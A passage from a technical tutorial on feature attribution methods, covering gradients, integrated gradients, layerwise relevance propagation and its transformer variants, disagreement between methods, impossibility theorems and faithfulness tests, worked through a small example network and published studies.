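exp(Sₖ + g) / Σ exp(Sⱼ + g) = exp(Sₖ) / Σ exp(Sⱼ)
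```

However, the gradient of every score changes by the gradient of g. Suppose y is one of a classifier's scores. If a developer adds 10·x2 to every score, the gradient of y at (1,1,1) becomes (0, 10, 0.5). The map then shows x2 as by far the most important input, although the added term doesn't affect the classification. A developer could add such a term to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature.

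It could also happen by accident. Standard classifier training compares only the probabilities with the correct labels, so it doesn't directly determine any term shared by all the class scores. A sharp, sensible-looking map of a class score may therefore show something that doesn't affect the choice between classes. The gradient of the probability excludes the shared term but shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 1. The gradient of the difference between two classes' scores avoids both problems and shows which input changes would favour one class over the other.

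A gradient map supports a claim about how sensitive one output is to very small changes at one input. In the example, it supports the claim that near (1,1,1), y rises by 0.5 per unit of x3 and doesn't respond to small changes in x1 or x2. The map doesn't list the features the network used, since x1 and x2 together account for two thirds of the output. Integrated gradients support a claim about the whole change in output from a reference input, but only along one line, and most points on that line may be unlike any real data.

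### Scores for words and tokens

A user can't raise a word slightly, so for a language model the gradient applies to the vectors that represent the tokens, called embeddings. An embedding may have thousands of numbers, each with its own gradient, and the user has to combine them into one score per token. One option is the length of the gradient vector, which measures how sensitive the output is to the embedding. Another is gradient × input, which multiplies each number by its gradient and adds the results. They can rank the same tokens differently:

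| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Length of gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.58 | 0.1 |
| B | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Token A scores higher by length, but its two products, 0.6 and −0.5, nearly cancel. In either case, the small change that the score describes leads to a vector that usually doesn't correspond to any token, so the score may be a poor guide to what happens when someone deletes or replaces the word.

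Integrated gradients need a reference embedding, and Sundararajan and colleagues used all zeros. No text produces this input, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. They applied the method to a model that predicts the type of answer a question needs. The phrase "how many" scored highly for numerical answers, as expected, but the name "charles" scored highly for yes/no answers. This suggests that the model had learned an accidental pattern, which a user could check by changing the name and running the model again.

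A user can explain a language model's whole response by taking the gradient of the response's log-probability, which scores every token in the prompt with one forward and one backward pass. Integrated gradients take much more computation because they repeat both passes at every step. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model because the model was so nonlinear. For the 98-sentence text in the ContextCite example, even 100 steps would take more computation than removing each sentence in turn, but would score every token instead of every sentence.

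## Layerwise relevance propagation: passing the output score back through the layers

Layerwise relevance propagation starts from the score a network gave one input, splits it among the units in the layer below, and repeats the split until it reaches the input features. The share that a unit or feature receives is its relevance. In a classifier, positive relevance counts as evidence for the class being scored, and negative relevance as evidence against it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers.

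The method needs access to all the weights and activations, one input, and a propagation rule for every type of layer. It doesn't need a reference input, and the layers don't have to be differentiable. One forward pass and one backward pass give the relevance of every input feature and hidden unit. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) lists versions for LSTMs (an older type of network for text) and for some classifiers that aren't neural networks, such as support vector machines.

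### Propagation rules

Bach and colleagues' main requirement is conservation, which means that the relevance in every layer adds up to the output score:

```
f(x) = Σ relevance of last hidden layer = … = Σ relevance of input features
```

The basic rule splits a unit's relevance in proportion to what each unit below contributed to it:

```
zᵢⱼ = xᵢ · wᵢⱼ          zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ
Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ
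```

Here xᵢ is the activation of the lower unit i, wᵢⱼ is its weight in the upper unit j, bⱼ is the constant added in unit j (its bias), and R is relevance.

At (1,1,1), the example network's output of 1.5 is the sum of 2 from h1, −1 from h2 and 0.5 from h3, and these contributions are the hidden units' relevances. The unit h1 passes 1 to each of x1 and x2. The unit h2 computes 1 + 1 − 1, so it passes −1 to x1, −1 to x2 and +1 to its bias. The final relevances are 0 for x1, 0 for x2, 0.5 for x3 and 1 for the bias.

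To pass the whole score back to the inputs, a user can leave the bias out of the split, so that h2 passes −0.5 to each of x1 and x2. Another option is to keep only positive contributions, which splits the output's 1.5 between h1 and h3 in the ratio 2 to 0.5 and gives h2 nothing.

| Rule | x1 | x2 | x3 | Absorbed by the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Basic, without the bias in the split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
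| Gamma, with γ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Positive-only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 1.5, so conservation alone doesn't determine how the score is divided among the inputs. Bach and colleagues made the same point with a rule that splits the score according to the absolute size of each contribution. This rule satisfies conservation, but when the score is positive, it treats even the inputs that lowered the score as evidence for the class.

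The gamma rule lies between the basic and positive-only rules. For a unit with a positive zⱼ, it is

```
Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ + γ·zᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γ·Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ
```

where z⁺ equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Setting γ to 0 gives the basic rule, and a very large γ gives the positive-only rule, zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺. Favouring positive contributions makes heatmaps less noisy, but it can also credit an input that the model ignores, a problem that Sarpong and Commey note for some rules. Suppose the example network had two more units, both equal to ReLU(x4), and added one to the output and subtracted the other. The input x4 would never affect the output. At (1,1,1,1), the positive-only rule would still give it 0.43, twice as much as x3.

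The epsilon rule limits the large scores that small denominators produce. If two inputs contribute 1 and −0.99, their sum zⱼ is 0.01, and the basic rule turns a relevance of 1 into scores of 100 and −99. The epsilon rule moves zⱼ away from zero by a small amount ε. With ε = 0.1, the scores are about 9.1 and −9, but ε absorbs 91% of the relevance.

### The link to gradients and Taylor expansions

In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient × input. Suppose that the relevance of each upper unit is its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to it. When a ReLU unit is on, its activation equals zⱼ, so zⱼ cancels:

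```
Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢ·wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · zⱼ · ∂y/∂hⱼ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ∂y/∂hⱼ = xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ
```

The same step works for every layer down to the input. The basic rule therefore has the same saturation problem as the gradient, and both give x1 and x2 a score of zero. The other rules give different scores, so they need a separate justification.

Montavon and colleagues derived propagation rules from Taylor expansions in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015). A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by a linear one. If the function is zero at that point, called a root point, the output is approximately a sum with one term per input. Each term is the gradient with respect to that input, multiplied by the difference between the input and its value at the root. A useful root for a whole network is hard to find, so deep Taylor decomposition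 expands one unit at a time. Different root points lead to different propagation rules.

For h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at (1,1), every point on the line x1 + x2 = 1 is a root. Choosing the root (0.5, 0.5) gives each input half of h2's activation, the same split as leaving out the bias, while choosing (0, 1) gives all of it to x1. The basic rule corresponds to the point (0,0), where h2 is also zero. But the unit is off there, so its gradient is zero and an expansion around (0,0) gives 0 at (1,1) instead of 1.

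In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) proved that these problems are general. If the root points stay fixed when a layer's input changes slightly, the result is the gradient times the distance from the root, which is much the same as gradient × input. If the root points move with the input, a suitable choice can justify any explanation. They also tested four rules on a small network with random weights, and every rule sometimes gave a root where the network had a different gradient, which the theory doesn't allow. This disproves the guarantee, but a test on one untrained network doesn't show how large the errors are in practice.

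### Rules that ignore later layers

Sixt and colleagues found in 2020 that with certain rules, including the positive-only rule, the heatmap hardly depends on the network's later layers or on the class it is meant to explain. Each step of the positive-only rule takes a weighted average, and repeated averaging removes the differences between starting points.

Suppose every layer has two units, and each passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts in the left unit, the split is 60/40 after one layer and 52/48 after two. After five layers it is within 0.02 percentage points of 50/50, and the same is true if all the relevance starts in the right unit. The class determines where the relevance starts, so the relevance that reaches the input barely depends on the class.

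Kohlbrenner and colleagues responded in 2020 by using the positive-only rule in convolutional layers and the basic rule in the fully connected layers above them. The heatmaps then changed with the class. Sixt and Landgraf accept this result but argue that the maps still don't reflect the later convolutional layers. The upper layers can only brighten or darken regions of a fixed pattern, on a grid as coarse as 8 × 8.

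In 2022, Arras, Osman and Samek used a dataset of questions about pictures of simple objects to argue that deep Taylor explanations don't have the problem. When Sixt and Landgraf repeated the work, the positive-only maps looked the same for a correct answer and an incorrect one. Such maps can't explain why the network preferred one answer to the other, so this is more serious than failing a randomisation test, where some similarity between maps can be legitimate.

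The evidence therefore counts against using the positive-only rule throughout a deep network, but not against every combination of rules. Sarpong and Commey report that using different rules in different layers produces more faithful maps than any single rule, but there is no agreed way to choose the combination. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2019 guide by Montavon and colleagues that recommends inspecting the layers and asking people which kind of explanation they find most understandable. That advice favours maps that seem plausible to people, which may not be faithful to the model.

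Relevance maps have still led to discoveries. Samek and Müller describe a competition-winning image classifier that recognised horses partly by a copyright watermark that appeared on many of the horse photographs. The organisers and participants had missed this for years. Grouping the heatmaps of many horse images revealed four strategies. One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the watermark, one in portrait images and the other in landscape images.

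A relevance map shows how one score divides among the input features under stated rules. In the example, x3 receives 0.3 of the 1.5 under the positive-only rule, but replacing x3 with 0 lowers the output by 0.5. A causal claim about a feature therefore requires a separate test that changes the feature and runs the model again. For the horse classifier, this could mean covering the watermark or adding it to a picture without a horse.

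### New rules for transformers

Transformers contain three operations that the older rules don't handle well:

- Attention multiplies attention weights by value vectors. Both depend on the input, so it isn't obvious which should receive the relevance.
- Softmax returns positive numbers even when all its inputs are zero, so the inputs can't account for the whole output.
- Normalisation layers divide a vector by a measure of its own size. Doubling the vector leaves the result almost unchanged, so the gradient × input scores for this step add up to nearly zero and almost all the relevance disappears.

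*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted the method to rank a transformer's attention heads, but did not carry relevance down to the input. Several later attempts were numerically unstable because they passed relevance to units whose activation was zero, and the next step divided by that zero. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) show this in *AttnLRP* with a question about Mount Everest, where two such sets of rules produced scores as large as 10¹⁵, while more stable rules gave scores between −4 and 4.

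*XAI for Transformers* (Ali et al., 2022) identified attention heads and normalisation as the main causes of unreliable explanations and proposed a simpler solution. Its method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants, so only linear steps remain in those layers. AttnLRP also treats the divisor as a constant, but it passes relevance through the attention weights as well.

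| Operation | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight × value | All relevance goes to the value | Half goes to each |
| Softmax | Receives no relevance | Rᵢ = xᵢ · (Rᵢ from above − sᵢ · total R from above) |
| Query × key | Receives no relevance | Half goes to each |
| Division in normalisation layers | Divisor treated as a constant | Same |

Splitting a product equally matches the Shapley value with a reference of zero, because the product is zero unless both factors are present. In the softmax rule, xᵢ is an input to softmax and sᵢ is its output. Inputs of 2 and 0 give outputs of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has a relevance of 0, the first input receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives 0. The remaining 0.76 goes to a bias term, which represents the output that softmax would produce anyway. Achtibat and colleagues derived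 these rules from Taylor expansions, so Sixt and Landgraf's criticism applies, and the evidence for the rules has to come from tests.

Because AttnLRP gives relevance to queries and keys, it can help explain why a head attended to a particular token, which CP-LRP can't do. Both methods also score hidden units. When the language model Phi-1.5 completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", AttnLRP gave high relevance to a neuron that responds to text about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another one associated with sweets, and the model placed ice bears in a candy store. Since they changed both neurons together, the result doesn't show how much the first one had contributed to "Arctic". (Relevance scores can also help researchers choose which internal interventions to run, a use that belongs with causal tracing.)

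### Tests on language models

Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens once from most to least relevant and once from least to most relevant, then measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area means the scores better separate important tokens from unimportant ones. When Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles, the area was 10.93 for AttnLRP, 7.85 for CP-LRP, 4.05 for integrated gradients and 0.18 for gradient × input.

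On an image transformer, the rule used for the linear layers mattered much more than the treatment of attention. Switching from the epsilon rule to the gamma rule raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06, while AttnLRP, which treats attention differently, scored 6.19 with the gamma rule. γ needs tuning for each model and dataset.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP's scores for a product of three inputs depend on the order of multiplication, as Deep SHAP's do. The researchers built two small image classifiers that had the same weights and computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two classifiers had a correlation of only 0.79, whereas integrated gradients gave identical scores for both.

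They also compared both methods with leave-one-out on BERT, an older language model, using two sets of film reviews. In the last two columns, a larger area is better, as in the previous test.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, short texts | Correlation with leave-one-out, long texts | Removal-test area, short texts | Removal-test area, long texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
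| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

You and colleagues conclude that passing relevance through softmax is a major source of error. That follows only if leave-one-out is the right standard. On long reviews, leave-one-out did much worse than either method at ranking tokens for cumulative removal. Long reviews probably repeat their opinion in several places, so removing one word at a time changes little. The low correlations still show that relevance scores are a poor substitute for measuring the effect of removing a single token.

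In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) used grammar to decide in advance which words should matter. In "The officers that love the skater smile", the verb is "smile" rather than "smiles" because its subject is "officers". They collected about 28,600 Wikipedia sentences in which at least one noun of the opposite number, such as "skater", stood between the subject and the verb. Using only sentences where the model chose the correct verb form, they explained the difference between its scores for the two forms. The table shows how often at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

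| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 88% |
| CP-LRP | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| ALTI-Logit | Not tested | 87% | 69% |
| Size of gradient | 78% | 59% | 28% |
| Gradient × input | 29% | 26% | 37% |
| Random scores | 8% | 28% | 24% |

ALTI-Logit also divides up the output score, but it doesn't trace contributions back through the MLP layers. It did best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP did best on Llama, including on the larger versions of both models. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. A good result on one model family is therefore weak evidence about another.

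The subject isn't always the only evidence. In the example sentence, "love" also shows that "officers" is plural, so a faithful map could highlight that word and get a lower score for it.

Gradient × input performed poorly, yet Arras and colleagues proved that both CP-LRP and AttnLRP are versions of it. To compute them, software treats certain quantities, such as the normalisation divisor, as constants during the backward pass. This changes the gradients but not the model's output. On GPT-2, treating a few quantities as constants raised the success rate from no better than chance to over 70%.

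### The cost of writing rules

Every new type of layer may need another rule. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) gives an example from a weather model. The model's transformer shifts the image grid between layers, so the researchers had to write code that moves the relevance back to the right locations. They also had to choose rules for the normalisation layers and for the skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

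Even the standard transformer rules may be incomplete. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier versions ignore positional encoding, the information a transformer receives about token order. Ignoring it breaks conservation and loses the relevance that belongs to a token's position. *HiLRP* (2026), a version for image transformers, adds a safeguard because normalisation layers can silently reduce the relevance in deep layers to zero.

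*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) calls writing a rule for every type of layer unsustainable. It proposes writing rules for elementary operations such as addition and multiplication, so that software can combine the rules for any architecture built from those operations. This would save much of the programming, but someone still has to decide how each operation divides relevance. Researchers haven't settled on one rule for attention. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts AttnLRP's rules for models that handle both images and text, while *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes a newer method, DAVE, that holds the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does.

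Arras and colleagues suggest checking for programming errors in CP-LRP by setting all the model's biases to zero and confirming that the relevance adds up to the output score. This can reveal that a rule is missing, but not that a rule is poor. If a skip connection adds 9 from the earlier layer to 1 from the attention output, a proportional rule divides a relevance of 10 into 9 and 1. The equal split that the researchers chose for the weather model divides it into 5 and 5, and both rules pass the check because the parts add up to 10.

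## Why input attributions disagree and what they can predict

For the example network at (1,1,1), the five input attribution methods and their variants give these scores:

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient, gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| LIME, narrow kernel (λ = 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
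| LIME, widest kernel (λ = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP, reference (0,0,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, reference (0,0,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relevance propagation, positive-only rule | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Most of these fall into two groups. The gradient, leave-one-out and narrow-kernel LIME depend on the output near (1,1,1). Neither a tiny change nor removing one input brings x1 + x2 below 1 there, so x1 and x2 score zero or almost zero.

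SHAP, wide-kernel LIME and integrated gradients also use inputs where x1 + x2 is below 1, and they give x1 and x2 a score of 0.5 each. The positive-only rule belongs to neither group because its scores come from the network's weights rather than its outputs on a particular set of inputs.

### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight attribution methods all fit a linear model to the network around one input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood, meaning the altered inputs they use, and in the loss, which determines what the linear model has to match. With zero as the reference, the eight are:

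| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny random shifts in every feature | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Larger random shifts | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs | Same as SmoothGrad | Outputs |
| Gradient × input | The whole input multiplied by a number just below 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | The whole input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
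| LIME | Random sets of features switched off, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Random sets of features switched off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Leave-one-out | One feature switched at a time | Outputs |

Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM don't fit this scheme. The scheme doesn't list relevance propagation, but it covers that method's basic rule in ReLU networks, where the rule equals gradient × input.

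Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. If no linear model matches the network everywhere, any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood is inaccurate in some other. In the example network, the function 1 + 0.5·x3 gives the right output for (1,1,1) and when any one feature is removed from it, but at (0,0,1) it gives 1.5 instead of 0.5. The function 0.25 + 0.5·(x1 + x2 + x3) is off by exactly 0.25 on all eight on/off inputs. Which explanation is better depends on which inputs the user wants it to cover.

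Methods can disagree even on a linear model, whose slopes are the same in every neighbourhood. For y = 3·x1 + x2 at (1,10), the gradient is (3,1) and ranks x1 first. Gradient × input, and SHAP with a reference of zero, give (3,10) and rank x2 first. Han and colleagues saw this split on a neural network that predicted life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. Gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar scores, while LIME, SHAP, leave-one-out, integrated gradients and gradient × input formed another cluster. The example network doesn't show this split because every input there is 1, so multiplying by the input changes nothing. Its two groups differ instead in how far the altered inputs are from the original, because SHAP also removes x1 and x2 together, which leave-one-out never does.

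Han and colleagues propose choosing between methods by testing whether they return a linear model's own coefficients. For continuous data, this test favours gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME. The test is reasonable, but if an applicant asks how much their income contributed to a linear model's decision, the answer is the income coefficient multiplied by their income.

A better argument against using on/off methods on continuous data is that they can miss what happens between the two values they compare. The function sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so switching x off, from 1 to 0, gives it a score of zero, although the output reaches 1 at x = 0.5. Han and colleagues found none of the eight methods suitable for inputs with several unordered values, such as an applicant's occupation, because none tries the other possible values.

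### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. The interviewees objected when methods put different features at the top, ranked features in a different order or gave the same feature opposite signs, but not when only the scores differed, because nearly all thought scores from different methods weren't comparable.

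Krishna and colleagues defined measures based on these complaints. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that hold the same position in both explanations, and sign agreement counts only those with the same sign. The researchers compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on tabular, text and image data.

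- On a neural network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features, gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly, as the account by Han and colleagues predicts. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, some defendants' rankings were negatively correlated.
- On a news classifier, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.
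- On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored superpixels, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

Some of the difference between tables and text comes from the measure. Two random rankings of seven features agree on a given position one time in seven, but for a text of 44 words, about the average here, they agree one time in 44. A rank agreement below 0.1 for text is low, but it can still be well above chance.

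In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. People who choose by intuition get the most plausible explanation, which may not be the most faithful one, and they miss the unexpected behavior that an explanation is supposed to reveal.

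Fourteen participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven had a favourite method or rule of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two measured faithfulness. The sample is small, but it gives no evidence that practitioners had a standard procedure.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that attribution methods agree more, and lets the developer control how much they disagree. This spares users a difficult choice between methods. But agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness. In the example network, leave-one-out and the gradient already both give x1 and x2 a score of zero.

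### The impossibility theorem

Users could accept disagreement between methods if each method's attributions reliably predicted something about the model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for a large class of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, the attributions can fail to answer practical questions about what the model does near an input. For example, a rejected applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise their score, and an auditor may want to know whether the model ignores a feature it shouldn't use.

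The theorem covers methods with two properties. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the reference inputs. Linearity, in the form that matters here, means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Together they fix the scores for such a model:

```
score of feature i = gᵢ(xᵢ) − average of gᵢ over the reference inputs
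```

The formula contains the function's value at the input and its average over the reference inputs, but nothing about whether the function rises or falls near the input. Suppose three models each have one feature, the input is x = 5, and the reference inputs are 0 and 10:

| | x = 0 | x = 4 | x = 5 | x = 6 | x = 10 | Score at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
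| Model B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Near x = 5, A's output rises, B's falls and C's stays the same. Since there is only one feature, any complete method gives it a score of 0.5 in all three models.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test that uses the scores to give a yes or no answer to a question such as "does the output rise with this feature near this input?" The test's sensitivity is its lowest probability of giving a yes across all models for which yes is the correct answer, and its specificity is its lowest probability of giving a no across all models for which no is correct. Guessing yes at random with probability q gives a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q, which sum to 1. Their theorem shows that no test based on complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher sum.

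Models A and B have the same score, so a test based on that score must return yes with the same probability q for both. The correct answer is yes for A and no for B, so the test is right with probability q for A and 1 − q for B. Adding more features doesn't help if the class of possible models is rich enough to construct a similar pair using one feature while the others stay the same.

The proof therefore requires a model class in which behaviour near the input can vary freely while behaviour elsewhere compensates for it. Neural networks easily satisfy this condition. Some of the reference inputs must also lie outside the region in question, as 0 and 10 lie outside the range from 4 to 6.

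The example network shows the same problem, though it wasn't designed to. At (1,1,1), x1 and x3 both have a Shapley value of 0.5. Moving x1 alone anywhere between 0 and 1 leaves y at 1.5, while moving x3 alone from 1 to 0 lowers y steadily to 1. The two scores alone don't show which input the output responds to.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested SHAP and integrated gradients on eight datasets, where the methods often did little better than guessing on such questions. The experiments matter because a theorem about all possible models might not have been relevant to the models that training produces.

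Their remedy is to define the question first and then query the model directly. To find out whether x1 matters between 0 and 1, the user keeps x2 and x3 fixed, tries several values of x1 and compares the outputs. This needs only black-box access. If the output differs at 5% or more of the values in the range, 59 random queries have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Queries can still miss a narrower spike, and a thorough search takes many queries when many features may change together. But for a question about one feature, querying the model is simpler than computing Shapley values and gives a more direct answer.

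### Limits of the theorem

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in a rich class, but attribution scores may still be informative for a particular model. It doesn't apply to linear models, where the score is the coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its average. Nor does it apply to gradients when they are used to predict the effect of sufficiently small changes, which is what they measure. Leave-one-out is also outside the theorem because it isn't complete, and its score is the result of one query.

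In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) worked out what a user has to know about a model before an explanation becomes useful. They start with all the functions the model might be and keep those that give the observed prediction. They then keep only those that also give the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs.

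| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a limit on the size of the gradient | Functions that also have a limit on how fast the gradient changes |
| SHAP with marginal filling | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees with a maximum depth |

A SHAP score at one input depends only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can put each of the remaining inputs in its own tiny region and give it any output without changing the scores. This is true even for sums of single-feature trees, the kind of model on which SHAP is usually considered most successful.

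Günther and colleagues conclude that an explanation should come with information about how stable the model is. Suppose the gradient for one feature is 0.5, and the developer can guarantee that the gradient changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. Raising the feature by 1 then raises the output by between 0.45 and 0.55. Without the guarantee, the gradient puts no limits on the result. An explanation counts as "informative" by their standard if it rules out even a few patterns of predictions near the input, so an informative explanation can still be of little use.

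*Towards trustable SHAP scores* proposes new definitions of v(S), the value SHAP assigns to a set of features, partly because SHAP sometimes ranks irrelevant features above relevant ones. The theorem still applies to any version that remains complete and linear.

Another impossibility result concerns training. Suppose x4 is an exact copy of x3 in the data. One training run may produce a network that uses x3, and another an equally accurate network that uses x4, so a ranking that is faithful to each network has to change between them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful, stable across training runs and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. The feature with the highest SHAP score changed between runs in 68% of 77 public datasets. SHAP may be right about each network, but a claim that x3 matters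 more than x4 for the task requires comparing several trained models.

### Testing whether scores are faithful

Deletion and insertion curves are the most common tests of faithfulness. A deletion test removes features from the highest score to the lowest and records the output after each step. A faithful ranking should make the output fall quickly, which gives a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts from the reference input and adds features in the same order, so a large area is better. For the example network, with zero as the replacement, the results are:

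| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Outputs during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 2.75 | 0, 1, 1, 1.5 | 2.75 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1, 0 | 3.25 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.5 | 3.25 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1.5, 1, 1, 0 | 2.75 | 0, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 2.75 |

The ranking x1, x3, x2 is the best for insertion and the worst for deletion. Insertion raises the output quickly if one of the two redundant inputs comes first and the other last, since the second adds nothing. But separating them slows the drop in output during deletion, because either one can stand in for the other until both are removed. A method can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other without any change in how faithful it is.

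The results of both tests also depend on what replaces a feature. Suppose the model is y = x1 + x2 and the input is (3, 10), where x1 averages 0 and x2 averages 9. Replacing x1 with 0 lowers the output by 3, and replacing x2 with 0 lowers it by 10, so x2 should rank first. If each feature is replaced with its average instead, the drops are 3 and 1, so x1 should rank first. For images, blurring a patch looks more natural than filling it with a flat colour, but it keeps some of the information that the flat colour would remove.

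Han and colleagues demonstrated the effect on the life-expectancy network by altering the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely change the output. LIME, SHAP, leave-one-out, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best when the features were set to zero, but gradient and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added instead. Methods did best when the test changed features the same way they do, so a ranking of methods is meaningful only for users who care about that kind of change.

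Remove and retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018, deals with unnatural inputs. The researcher removes the highest-scoring features from every image in the dataset, trains a new model on the altered images and measures the loss in accuracy. Because the new model has seen such images in training, a drop in accuracy should come from the missing information rather than from unfamiliar inputs. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods ranked pixels no better than a random ranking.

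But ROAR tests a different model from the one being explained. If x4 is a copy of x3, removing x3 and retraining doesn't reduce accuracy, even if the original model relied entirely on x3, because the new model can use x4. The outline of the removed region can also reveal the correct label, for example if it is shaped like a bird. Krishna and colleagues also point out that users often can't retrain the model.

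Planted features provide a known answer. The researcher adds an artefact, such as a small mark, to the training images of one class, confirms that the trained model relies on it, and checks whether the attribution highlights it. This assumes that a method that finds an obvious planted mark will also find the subtler patterns that models pick up by accident. (Weight-randomisation tests check something weaker, since Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, treat sensitivity to the weights as necessary for faithfulness but not as proof of it.)

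Artefacts are also much easier to find when one knows what to look for. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues trained image models to rely on planted artefacts and tested whether explanations would reveal them to someone who didn't know what they were. The methods were ineffective, especially for artefacts without a visible location, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to an artefact when the model didn't rely on it. These results make discoveries like the horse watermark less reassuring, because such discoveries show that attribution can expose a spurious feature but not how many it misses.

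### Explaining the failures of language models

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tested attribution on mistakes language models made on standard benchmarks. They identified the first wrong token in a response and a token that would have led the model back toward a correct answer, then used AttnLRP to explain the difference between the model's scores for the two. The models in the main analysis were small, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

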